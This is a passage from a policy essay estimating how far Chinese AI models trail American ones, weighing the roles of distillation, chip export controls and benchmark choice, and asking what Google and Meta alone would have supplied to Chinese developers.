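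A US official told Reuters that the government considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between US and Chinese models had narrowed. But two people familiar with the Chinese companies said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

If Amodei is right that the cost of a model of given quality falls about fourfold a year, a twofold saving from distillation corresponds to six months of progress and a fourfold saving to a year. But Epoch AI was estimating what distillation could achieve, and companies that lost access to American models could produce some of the same data with their own models or each other's. A more reasonable guess is that distillation saved Moonshot and MiniMax a few months. It probably saved DeepSeek less time on R1, because R1-Zero had already acquired most of R1's mathematical ability by training with automatically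 checked answers.

A model distilled from a stronger one doesn't always remain weaker. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) disputes a White House claim that distilled models never match the full performance of the original, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. A distilled model can surpass the original in a particular field if its developer adds good training of its own.

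### The restrictions of 2026

The simplest defence is to hide a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. Anthropic considers written reasoning the most valuable data for distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. It lets a student model imitate each step that led to an answer as well as the answer itself.

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted from Claude by 90% to 99%. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, The Straits Times reported in *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic said Zhipu had tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Zhipu did not immediately comment.

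The reduction applies to Claude's reasoning and not necessarily to its ordinary answers. The evidence for it comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Anthropic also now charges for some blocked requests, including legitimate ones that its filters stop by mistake.

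In an April memo, the White House promised to help companies defend themselves and to hold foreign distillers accountable. In June, the president directed agencies in a memorandum to work with AI companies on protection. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

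Part of the American industry objected in a joint letter on 24 July, in which Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection. The companies had commercial reasons to object, since Nvidia sells chips to developers everywhere and Meta used distillation to train Muse Glimmer. But they identified a real difficulty, because the same outputs can be used for research, for testing or to train a competitor's model.

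The restrictions had not stopped Chinese releases by the end of October. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro that month, and DeepSeek released an updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October. Both companies relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train these models, according to a report by The Information summarised in The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. Neither company immediately responded. If the report is right, Anthropic's defences were of limited use while Chinese firms could still train on the outputs of another strong model.

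There are some signs of a slowdown, but they are hard to attribute to distillation. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months if the restrictions are effective. Its starting figure of three to six months comes from Mozilla's September estimate for open-weight models. The article gives no source or calculation for the nine-month figure, which is better treated as a journalist's projection than as a measurement.

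### Whether Google's models could have been the teachers

The September advisory lists Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Claude and GPT among the models that Chinese companies distilled. Google has documented one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, but did not say who ran it. By Lambert's method, that comes to 1 to 2.5 billion tokens, about as much as DeepSeek allegedly took from Claude.

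For a time, Google's models were a more convenient source of training data than OpenAI's, because Google at first showed users Gemini's reasoning, while OpenAI never showed o1's. Some prominent early research on reasoning models used Gemini's reasoning. Google later hid it, and Lambert thinks this was probably for fear of distillation. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of characteristic words and phrases that suggests DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this analysis, because it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's data.

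Meta's Llama could have been a different kind of teacher, because anyone who downloads its weights can see its full output probabilities, which the original form of distillation requires. Meta also can't withdraw a downloaded copy. But Llama was a weak teacher for reasoning, since even Llama 4 Maverick scored below o1-preview on Epoch AI's index.

Claude would have been harder to replace for coding agents, the skill that MiniMax allegedly wanted most. In February 2026 Lambert thought no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at this work, though he expected its advantage to fade within months. Without Anthropic, MiniMax would have had to use a somewhat worse teacher model or wait for Google to improve. Gemini could have been the teacher for most other skills, but only once Google was selling a model with those skills, and its first reasoning model came 98 days after OpenAI's.

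## How far Chinese models trail, and how much of the lag is due to chips

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary widely. On Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, and American companies built every frontier model in that period. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report concluded that the gap "has effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of scale and tests.

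### Why a gap of 3% can be many months

Stanford reported a 2.7% lead for the best American model in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* gives the scores as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. Arena's scale works like the one for rating chess players, where only the difference between two scores matters:

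expected share of votes for the stronger model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) ≈ 56%

The percentage gap depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap from 2.7% to 1.6% but leave that 56% unchanged.

How many months a 39-point gap represents depends on how fast the top score rises. An AI-generated digest in Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts DeepSeek's R1 at 1,400 in February 2025, 0.4% behind OpenAI's o1. The top score rose by about 97 points over the next 13 months, which would make the gap five months. By mid-November 2026 the leader was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,526, according to 金融界's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). That was only 23 points more than in March, and at that slower pace the gap would be more than 13 months. Neither conversion is reliable, because Arena's scores may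 not be fully comparable over time.

The ECI deals better with this problem because it estimates one underlying ability from many tests. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each test has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability:

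expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Suppose the slope is 0.2 and two models are 5 ECI points apart in ability. If a test's difficulty equals the weaker model's ability, the models score 50% and 73%. If the test is 15 ECI points easier, they score 95% and 98%. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 23 percentage points on the hard test and 3 on the easy one. The frontier has recently risen by 14 ECI points a year, so a 5-point difference is a little over four months of progress.

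### Why the choice of tests matters so much

The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported in October 2026 that Bloomberg Intelligence also found a gap of about 3%. On LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Bloomberg's analyst put the gap at 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. But only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

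Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, published an overhaul of its Intelligence Index. An updated version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 32, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. That is 55% of the leader's score, compared with 97% on the earlier set of tests.

The overhaul also widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, from 3 points to 12. Moonshot had yet to release Kimi's weights. Kimi scored 37% on a set of very hard exam questions, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34% on scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Kimi had the highest score of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another of the index's tests.

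Tests with private test sets or withheld answers now make up 60% of the index. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so the gap may have widened partly because Chinese developers trained their models for familiar tests. Parts of the new tests are also harder, which would spread the models' scores further apart even if no one had trained for the familiar ones.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap grew to 18 points in November, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. This time the main cause was a new American model. The top score had jumped seven points within weeks, so an 18-point gap doesn't necessarily mean a very long lag.

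When the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Scaling01 used it to compare two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 had reached a level that American models had passed 1.2 to 1.6 months earlier. On a preliminary ECI score, the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI later gave K3 a score nearly two points higher, but that score still falls between those of the same two American models, so the estimate does not change.

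Scaling01 trusts the ECI more because 58% of the other index at the time consisted of agent tasks and short coding problems, which developers can readily train models to do better through reinforcement learning. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

These figures measure how long ago American models reached the level of today's best Chinese model. Chinese developers may take longer than that to reach today's frontier. Scaling01 projected that they would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release, though this assumes that past trends continue.

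Other estimates in months are fairly close to Epoch AI's average. The UK's AI Security Institute has put the lag at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI comparison that put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI also estimates a four-month lag since January 2026, but that is between open-weight and closed models, not directly between Chinese and American ones.

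### Counting the records again

A later Epoch AI table, with data as of 1 September 2026, allows an update of the seven-month average. Starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, American developers set 18 records, counting only the best model released on any one day. OpenAI set 13, Anthropic three, Google two and Meta none. Google's two models held the record for a combined 39 of nearly 1,270 days.

Chinese models had matched 15 of the 18 by September 2026, after an average of 7.0 months. In this table, they took 18 months to match GPT-4, longer than Epoch AI's stated maximum of 14. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B had come within one point of GPT-4 three months before that, and the margin of error is several points, so a small revision to the scores can change a single lag substantially. Without GPT-4, the average falls to 6.2 months.

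The lag shows no clear trend. Chinese developers took 9.4 months to match o3, 8.0 for GPT-5, 6.0 for Gemini 3 Pro and 7.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro. The average leaves out the three records that no Chinese model had yet matched. The oldest, set by GPT-5.4 Pro, had stood for almost six months.

### Chinese models against Google and Meta alone

The same table can show how far Chinese models trailed Google and Meta, ignoring every other American company. The left-hand column below lists each Google or Meta model that beat all earlier models from either company. A negative number means the Chinese model came first.

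| Google or Meta model | Released | ECI | First Chinese model to match it | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B (Meta) | Feb 2023 | 109.7 | InternLM-20B | 6.8 |
| PaLM 2-L | May 2023 | 114.7 | Yi-34B | 5.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Dec 2023 | 116.9 | Yi-34B | −1.3 |
| Llama 3-70B (Meta) | Apr 2024 | 122.6 | DeepSeek-V2 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 127.2 | Qwen2.5-72B | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | Jul 2024 | 129.0 | Qwen2.5-72B | 1.9 |
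| Gemini 1.5 Pro, updated | Sep 2024 | 132.7 | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Dec 2024 | 135.2 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Jan 2025 | 136.2 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 (a day earlier) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 144.6 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, updated | Jun 2025 | 145.8 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
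| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 154.6 | Kimi K3 | 4.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | Aug 2026 | 155.2 | Kimi K3 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Aug 2026 | 157.1 | Kimi K3 | −0.9 |

The average lag is 2.7 months, well under half the lag behind all American developers. This is probably somewhat too low, because the table has no score for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model of early 2024. Some score differences are also tiny. Kimi K3 beat Gemini 3.7 Flash by 0.2 points, far less than the margin of error. Google was soon ahead again. In late October, Artificial Analysis gave its Gemini 4 Argon 50 points, four more than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

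This is not an estimate of what would have happened without OpenAI and Anthropic. Google was racing OpenAI and would probably have released several of these models later without that competition. The Chinese release dates would have changed too, since DeepSeek learned from both GPT-3 and o1.

But the table does show that Chinese developers have not always followed Google and Meta. When DeepSeek released R1, neither company had a model as good, so neither could have shown DeepSeek that this level of performance was possible.

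### Export controls and the rental loophole

Chinese developers could also be behind because they have fewer and worse chips. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China. It broadened the rules a year later to cover more countries and uses, according to Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway To Export*.

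Chinese companies could still rent the same chips abroad. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres, according to Forbes Ukraine's *Китайські Alibaba та ByteDance тренують ШІ-моделі за кордоном, щоб отримати чипи Nvidia*. Two of the newspaper's sources said Chinese companies had done much more training in Singapore and Malaysia since April 2025, when the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20.

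The Biden administration wrote the AI Diffusion Rule to close such loopholes. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*).

DeepSeek was an exception because it trained in China, partly on Nvidia chips it had bought before the ban. A failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips delayed one of its models in 2025, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). This is unusually direct evidence that chips held DeepSeek back, because it had already trained a frontier-class model on Nvidia hardware.

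Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, won't remove the problem. According to Tom's Hardware, it can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin when running models. It also has half the memory and moves data in and out of memory about a fifth as fast. China would need many more Huawei chips, and much more electricity, to do the same work.

### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold gap?

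According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, and OpenAI spent even more. In its essay, Epoch considers whether ingenuity could make up for a gap that large. A new method helps a poorer lab catch up only if it helps that lab more than its richer rivals, because the gap stays the same if every lab becomes twice as efficient.

A lab with less compute could try to catch up by inventing better methods faster. Scarcity encourages this, and a failed experiment wastes less compute when training runs are small. But testing ideas takes a lot of compute, and some inventions, including the transformer, save more compute at larger scale. American labs also pay better. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

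Copying lets a lab skip the work of discovering a method, but American labs can copy Chinese methods too, especially when Chinese labs publish them. Copying also takes time. If a Chinese lab understood a new American model on the day of its release, it might still need three months to train its own, while the American lab kept advancing. Zhipu and MiniMax spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still have to do most of the research themselves.

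Distillation more clearly favours the poorer lab, but probably not by a factor of ten. The essay concludes that poorer labs probably can't close the gap through efficiency alone, though a breakthrough as big as reasoning models could change this.

It is possible to estimate roughly how long a lag the chip shortage should cause. Suppose Chinese and American labs know exactly the same methods, and better methods cut the cost of a given quality fourfold each year, as Dario Amodei guessed. A lab with a tenth of the compute must then wait until the methods are ten times as efficient:

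log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.66 years, or 20 months

If the lab's supply of compute also triples every year, the two improvements multiply and the wait is shorter:

log 10 ÷ log (4 × 3) ≈ 0.93 years, or 11 months

The actual lag of about seven months is shorter than either. On these assumptions, the chip shortage could more than explain the lag, even if Chinese labs are not short of ideas. The shorter lag also implies that something has been offsetting the shortage, and distillation and efficient designs like DeepSeek's are the obvious candidates. Alternatively, tenfold may overstate the gap for the strongest Chinese companies, since Alibaba and ByteDance have far more money than Zhipu and MiniMax.

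Data on individual models also suggest that factors other than compute contribute to the lag. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and speculatively puts xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26, about 120 times as much. Kimi came out four months later and scored less than one point lower on the ECI. Grok was probably inefficient for its size, so this is an extreme case, but it shows how much a developer's methods can matter.

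According to a remark attributed to Liang Wenfeng in 2026, compute explains every difference between Chinese and American models. There is better evidence for his reported comment to investors that compute was DeepSeek's biggest constraint. The stronger claim conflicts with his 2024 estimate that Chinese developers were about four times less efficient. DeepSeek may have closed that gap since, but Liang was also raising money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to stress their importance.

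Jie Tang of Zhipu has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". The ECI showed no widening up to September 2026. But American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, and Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that China will narrow the gap much in the next two or three years.

### What a steady lag can show

A lag that stays near seven months looks like a sign of copying. If Chinese labs wait for each American result and then reproduce it, the lag is the time they need to understand the result and train a model, and that time may not change much from year to year.

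Labs working independently with fewer chips could also trail by a steady lag. The calculation above assumed no copying, and it gives a constant lag as long as the ratio of compute stays constant. Epoch AI tentatively thinks that the overall ratio has changed little, and that this explains why the capability gap has also changed little. The steady lag is therefore not enough to tell whether Chinese firms are followers.

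Sudden changes are more informative. A burst of Chinese reasoning models appeared too soon after OpenAI's o1 for a larger supply of chips to explain it, which suggests that Chinese labs were following, at least for that step. A sudden cut in chip supply would test whether chips explain the lag, because a lab that depends mainly on chips should fall further behind even if it can still see everything its rivals achieve.

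### The limits on rented compute

The United States began something close to such a cut on 19 November 2026. Earlier controls covered chip shipments to about 40 countries and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new BIS rule also requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

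National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with about the same arithmetic speed. With 750 of those chips, the run would have taken five months instead of 57 days, and newer flagship models need much more compute than V3.

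Moonshot, which prefers to rent computing power abroad, expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign capacity, according to unnamed people familiar with the companies who spoke to Reuters. One of them thought Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to about the middle of 2027. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters. It also scrapped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to The Information, and has been looking for capacity in Europe.

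Zhipu's delay is harder to interpret. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but did not. One source blamed the delay partly on American defences against distillation and said that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Zhipu still released an improved model in November, GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

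Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two restrictions should affect different stages of development (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Losing access to American models' outputs hurts post-training, which the smaller updates between flagships depend on. Losing rented chips hurts the large pretraining runs behind the flagships. If Chinese companies keep releasing good updates in 2027 while their flagships fall behind, chips are the more likely cause.

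The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend most on overseas data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Zhipu and DeepSeek have already worked with Huawei on training systems. Comparing these two pairs of companies would test the effect of chips better than the national average does, but imperfectly, because the companies also differ in how much money they have and how much they have distilled other models. The full effect of the licence requirement may take a while to appear, since BIS gave some operators that already rent to Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

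## What Google and Meta alone would have supplied

A Chinese firm that trails American developers by seven months may have benefited a lot or very little from the work of OpenAI and Anthropic. The size of the benefit depends on how much later Google and Meta would have produced the same results, and on whether the firm needed those results at all.

### Who argues what

The best evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic sped up China's AI progress comes from work on narrower questions, so the case has to be pieced together. Cottier estimated that GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind but made no such estimate for China. Epoch AI describes several labs following o1 within months but doesn't examine what they would have done without it.

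Toner, Xiao and Ding write in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) that pressure to keep up with American breakthroughs clearly spurred both Wu Dao 2.0 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot. They compare Chinese developers to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would probably slow down if the leaders did. Alvin Wang Graylin, on CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, calls the idea that China would keep going if the United States slowed down "complete BS".

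Toner and her co-authors say Chinese labs followed the makers of GPT-3, Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla. Two of those three models came from labs that Google owned, so the essay better supports the claim that China depended on foreign research than the claim that it depended on OpenAI. Its estimate of the gap is also out of date. In June 2023 Chinese researchers told Toner and her co-authors that they were at least two or three years behind, but a Chinese model matched GPT-4 after 18 months, and the average lag since then has been about six months.

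The opposing view is that Google's research would have led Chinese firms to much the same place. Liang Wenfeng thought that language models all rested on published papers and code, and that it was partly an accident that OpenAI was the one to make ChatGPT. In 2024 he told Yu that closed models could not stop others from catching up with OpenAI. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked on language models, told Cottier that somebody else would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale. She said Google clearly had the resources to do it before OpenAI, but she wasn't sure it would have been a priority.

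Turc's doubt is the main issue, since nobody seriously disputes that Google was able to build these systems. When Google did care about a problem, it could move very quickly. In January 2021 OpenAI presented CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Google published ALIGN, which does the same job, about five weeks later, so it must have been working on it already. Ding and Xiao list a Chinese model of this kind, Wen Lan 1.0, from March 2021, and its developers would have lost very little if CLIP had never existed.

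DeepMind could also set off a race without OpenAI. After it unveiled AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, despite limited public information. Epoch AI cites this as another example of the four-minute-mile effect.

### Followers by choice

Common Wealth's *Heads I Win, Tails I Win*, a 2025 briefing by Cecilia Rikap, argues that Chinese technology companies are fast followers because following is more profitable. The Chinese government keeps foreign AI out of the country, so a Chinese firm can win the home market by being first to offer a local version of a foreign product. Overtaking American firms would add few customers at home, and success abroad might provoke retaliation. Rikap cites Huawei, which led in 5G mobile networks until Washington persuaded other Western countries to exclude it, giving Ericsson and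 Nokia time to catch up.

She also tries to rule out the simpler explanation that Chinese firms lacked the ability. She collected 37,058 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2020, and found 8,614 with at least one co-author based in China. In those papers, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance all had ties to terms she associates with generative AI. She concludes that a lack of ability does not explain why no Chinese company made ChatGPT first.

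The keywords are a crude test. One of them is "relation extraction", which means labelling how things mentioned in a text are related and has little to do with generating text. The method also finds no generative AI at Baidu, which had released two versions of ERNIE by 2019 and was building one that could generate text. And even with experience in language models, no Chinese lab had one of GPT-3's size in 2020.

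The argument about incentives is more convincing, at least for the large companies. It fits Baidu, which had a conversational model in 2021 but launched a chatbot only after ChatGPT. DeepSeek is harder to explain this way. Rikap attributes R1's low cost to distillation, but R1-Zero learned to reason from automatically checked answers, and a firm that only wanted a local version of a foreign product would not have spent months inventing a new form of attention. Foreign markets have also been more open than she expected. Epoch AI notes that many of the most popular models on OpenRouter, which sells developers access to models, are Chinese, though OpenRouter's customers aren't typical.

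Even if Rikap is right, OpenAI still matters, because a firm that follows whoever leads will be late whenever the leader is late. Her position is therefore compatible with the claim that OpenAI sped China up. Both differ from Liang's view on how much later the leader would have been without OpenAI.

### Proof that scale works

Google's most likely substitutes for GPT-3 were LaMDA and PaLM. LaMDA, announced in May 2021, was the more independent of the two. It grew out of Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that Google had described in January 2020, so Google was already scaling up conversational models before GPT-3 appeared. PaLM, which followed in April 2022 with 540 billion parameters, was the closer substitute because it showed the same few-shot learning as GPT-3, but its researchers were by then measuring their work against GPT-3.

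Cottier estimated the date another way, by extending the growth trend in training compute before GPT-3. Compute for language models had risen about sixfold a year (10^0.8) over the whole deep-learning era. At that rate, a model with GPT-3's compute would have arrived in October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3. A trend fitted to more recent language models, with growth of nearly 13-fold a year (10^1.1), gives February 2021, nine months after GPT-3. Trends that included other kinds of AI gave much later dates, one in 2026, but he put most weight on the language-model trends. Overall, he estimated that GPT-3 came 11 months early, with a 90% interval of five to 17 months.

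He then shortened this to six months, partly because Turc had not found GPT-3 surprising. That is his estimate of how long another developer would have needed to discover the same thing, and Chinese labs would have heard only once the developer published. Google probably held PaLM back for a couple of months, and DeepMind held Gopher back for a year. If a rival had made the discovery in November 2020 and waited between two months and a year to publish, Chinese labs would have heard between January and November 2021. LaMDA's announcement falls in the middle of that range. A reasonable guess is that Chinese labs got the news about a year earlier because of GPT-3.

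A paper from Google might also have made less of an impression. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 without its usual blog post, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed at first. Google searches for the model stayed at 1% to 2% of their eventual peak until 11 July. They peaked between 19 and 25 July, when people with access to the API were posting examples on Twitter, including working software that GPT-3 had written. Google offered no comparable access to LaMDA. Researchers at BAAI and Huawei would have read and understood a Google paper, but the officials and investors who paid for Chinese models might have needed more persuading.

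### Proof that people want a chatbot

ChatGPT's training method had roots outside OpenAI. In a 2017 paper, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a program could learn from people's choices between two of its attempts. Common Wealth counts this paper among the building blocks of today's generative models. DeepMind later used the approach in Sparrow, a chatbot it described in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, though one of Sparrow's senior researchers, Geoffrey Irving, had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI. Google's own groups took a separate route in 2021, when they trained a model called FLAN on dozens of existing tasks rewritten as instructions, which needed no human rankings.

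The recipe would therefore have been available, but it is harder to say when a product would have appeared. DeepMind never released Sparrow, and Google opened its Bard chatbot to the public in March 2023 in response to ChatGPT. Meta was more willing to release its models. It put the chatbot BlenderBot 3 online for Americans in August 2022, but the largest version was built on OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3. In November 2022 it released Galactica, a model for scientists, and withdrew the public demo after three days of complaints about invented facts.

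Character.AI may be the best evidence that some company would have found the audience. Noam Shazeer and another former Google engineer who had worked on LaMDA founded it and opened it to the public in September 2022. In China, MiniMax's first product had about 100,000 users by the end of that year. With several companies trying, it seems likely that one would have had a hit by late 2023 or the first half of 2024, a year to 18 months after ChatGPT.

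### Weights, outputs and the remaining substitutes

Chinese firms took their open weights mainly from Meta, so removing OpenAI and Anthropic would have affected that supply only by changing Meta's reasons for releasing weights. Meta's OPT-175B would not have existed in the same form without GPT-3, and its weights went only to approved researchers. Llama, which Meta released in February 2023, was more useful to Chinese start-ups and owed less to OpenAI, though Meta advertised that a small version beat GPT-3 on most tests. Google released T5's weights in October 2019, seven months before OpenAI published GPT-3.

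It is less certain that Meta would have kept releasing open models if it had been leading. A challenger gains by giving away what its rival sells, but a leader would lose its own sales by doing so. According to Epoch AI, Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but Meta then backed away from that position, starting with reported discussions about replacing its largest Llama 4 model with a closed one. In April 2026, Meta said it would eventually offer open versions of its next models, but by then Chinese firms had strong open models.

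Chinese firms could have trained their models on Gemini's outputs from December 2023, when Google began selling access to it. Llama became a legal alternative in July 2024, when Meta changed its licence to let developers train other models on its outputs. Both models were weaker than the best from OpenAI and Anthropic at some skills.

| What Chinese firms used | Source | Likely substitute | Date of substitute | A reaction to OpenAI? |
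|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that scale works | GPT-3, May 2020 | LaMDA; PaLM | May 2021; April 2022 | LaMDA mostly not; PaLM partly |
| Proof of demand for a chatbot | ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | A chatbot from Google, Meta or former Google staff | Late 2023 to mid-2024 (a guess) | Bard was; Character.AI was not |
| Recipe for following instructions | OpenAI's papers of 2022 | FLAN; Sparrow | Sept 2021; Sept 2022 | Partly, through shared researchers |
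| Weights | Llama, Feb 2023 | Llama itself; before it OPT-175B and T5 | Feb 2023; May 2022; Oct 2019 | OPT was; Llama partly; T5 was not |
| Outputs for training | GPT and Claude models | Gemini | Dec 2023 | Partly, in its timing |
| Proof that reasoning can be trained | o1, Sept 2024 | Google's reasoning research | Mid-to-late 2025 (a guess) | Its actual release, Dec 2024, probably was |
| Goal of AGI | OpenAI, 2015 | DeepMind | 2010 | No |

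Google was working under pressure from OpenAI, so the actual dates are all probably too early as estimates of what would have happened without it. But Google might also have had more of the researchers who went to OpenAI, which would have moved the dates earlier. Ilya Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI, and Dario Amodei had worked at Baidu and then Google before joining. Some of the people who built GPT-3 would probably have been at Google arguing for the same experiment, though they might have found it harder to get a large share of the company's computers for it than they did at OpenAI.

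### When a late demonstration costs nothing

A delay in the demonstration doesn't always delay the follower. A firm needs several things before it can start building a model, including chips, staff and a reason to try, and it can't begin until the last of them arrives:

completion date = latest arrival among the necessary inputs + building time

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm's chips arrive in month 12 and that building the model takes six months. The firm finishes in month 18 whether the demonstration comes in month 0 or month 8, because it has to wait for its chips either way. The demonstration delays the model only if it comes after the chips. If it comes in month 20, for example, the firm finishes in month 26.

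This assumes the firm would have bought the chips anyway. If it orders them only after seeing the demonstration, and they take 12 months to arrive, each month of delay in the demonstration delays the final result by a month.

| Month of demonstration | Finished, if the chips were coming anyway | Finished, if the firm orders chips after the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 8 | 18 | 26 |
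| 20 | 26 | 38 |

Both patterns occurred in China. Peng Cheng Lab was probably already developing its Cloud Brain II system when GPT-3 appeared, so a short delay might have had little effect on PanGu-α. High-Flyer falls between the two, since GPT-3 apparently encouraged Liang to buy more chips, but the fund had already been buying them for years.

Building time isn't fixed either. It falls as other developers release tools and partial results that make the finished model easier to copy, a process Cottier calls a diffusion cascade. He rated software for training large models as the most important ingredient, at 5 out of 5, followed by details scattered across research papers at 4, and open datasets and smaller open models at 3 each. A firm that starts a year late can use what others released during that year, so it makes up part of the delay.

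OpenAI's secrecy about its own software mattered less than one might expect. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code beforehand, Meta would have saved about two weeks on OPT-175B, and EleutherAI, a volunteer group with less experience, would have saved about two months on a smaller model. A strong Chinese lab was probably more like Meta. The table of substitutes emphasizes proof so heavily because a capable lab could write its own code, but would not have spent the money without some reason to think the result would be worth having.

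### How the same labs held China back

OpenAI also slowed the spread of its work. Cottier guesses that it finished training GPT-3 about seven months before publishing the paper and could have published four months sooner. The delay seems to have been partly deliberate, to avoid hastening AGI. A fair comparison therefore assumes that Google would have trained the same model later but, if it didn't share that worry, might have announced it sooner after training.

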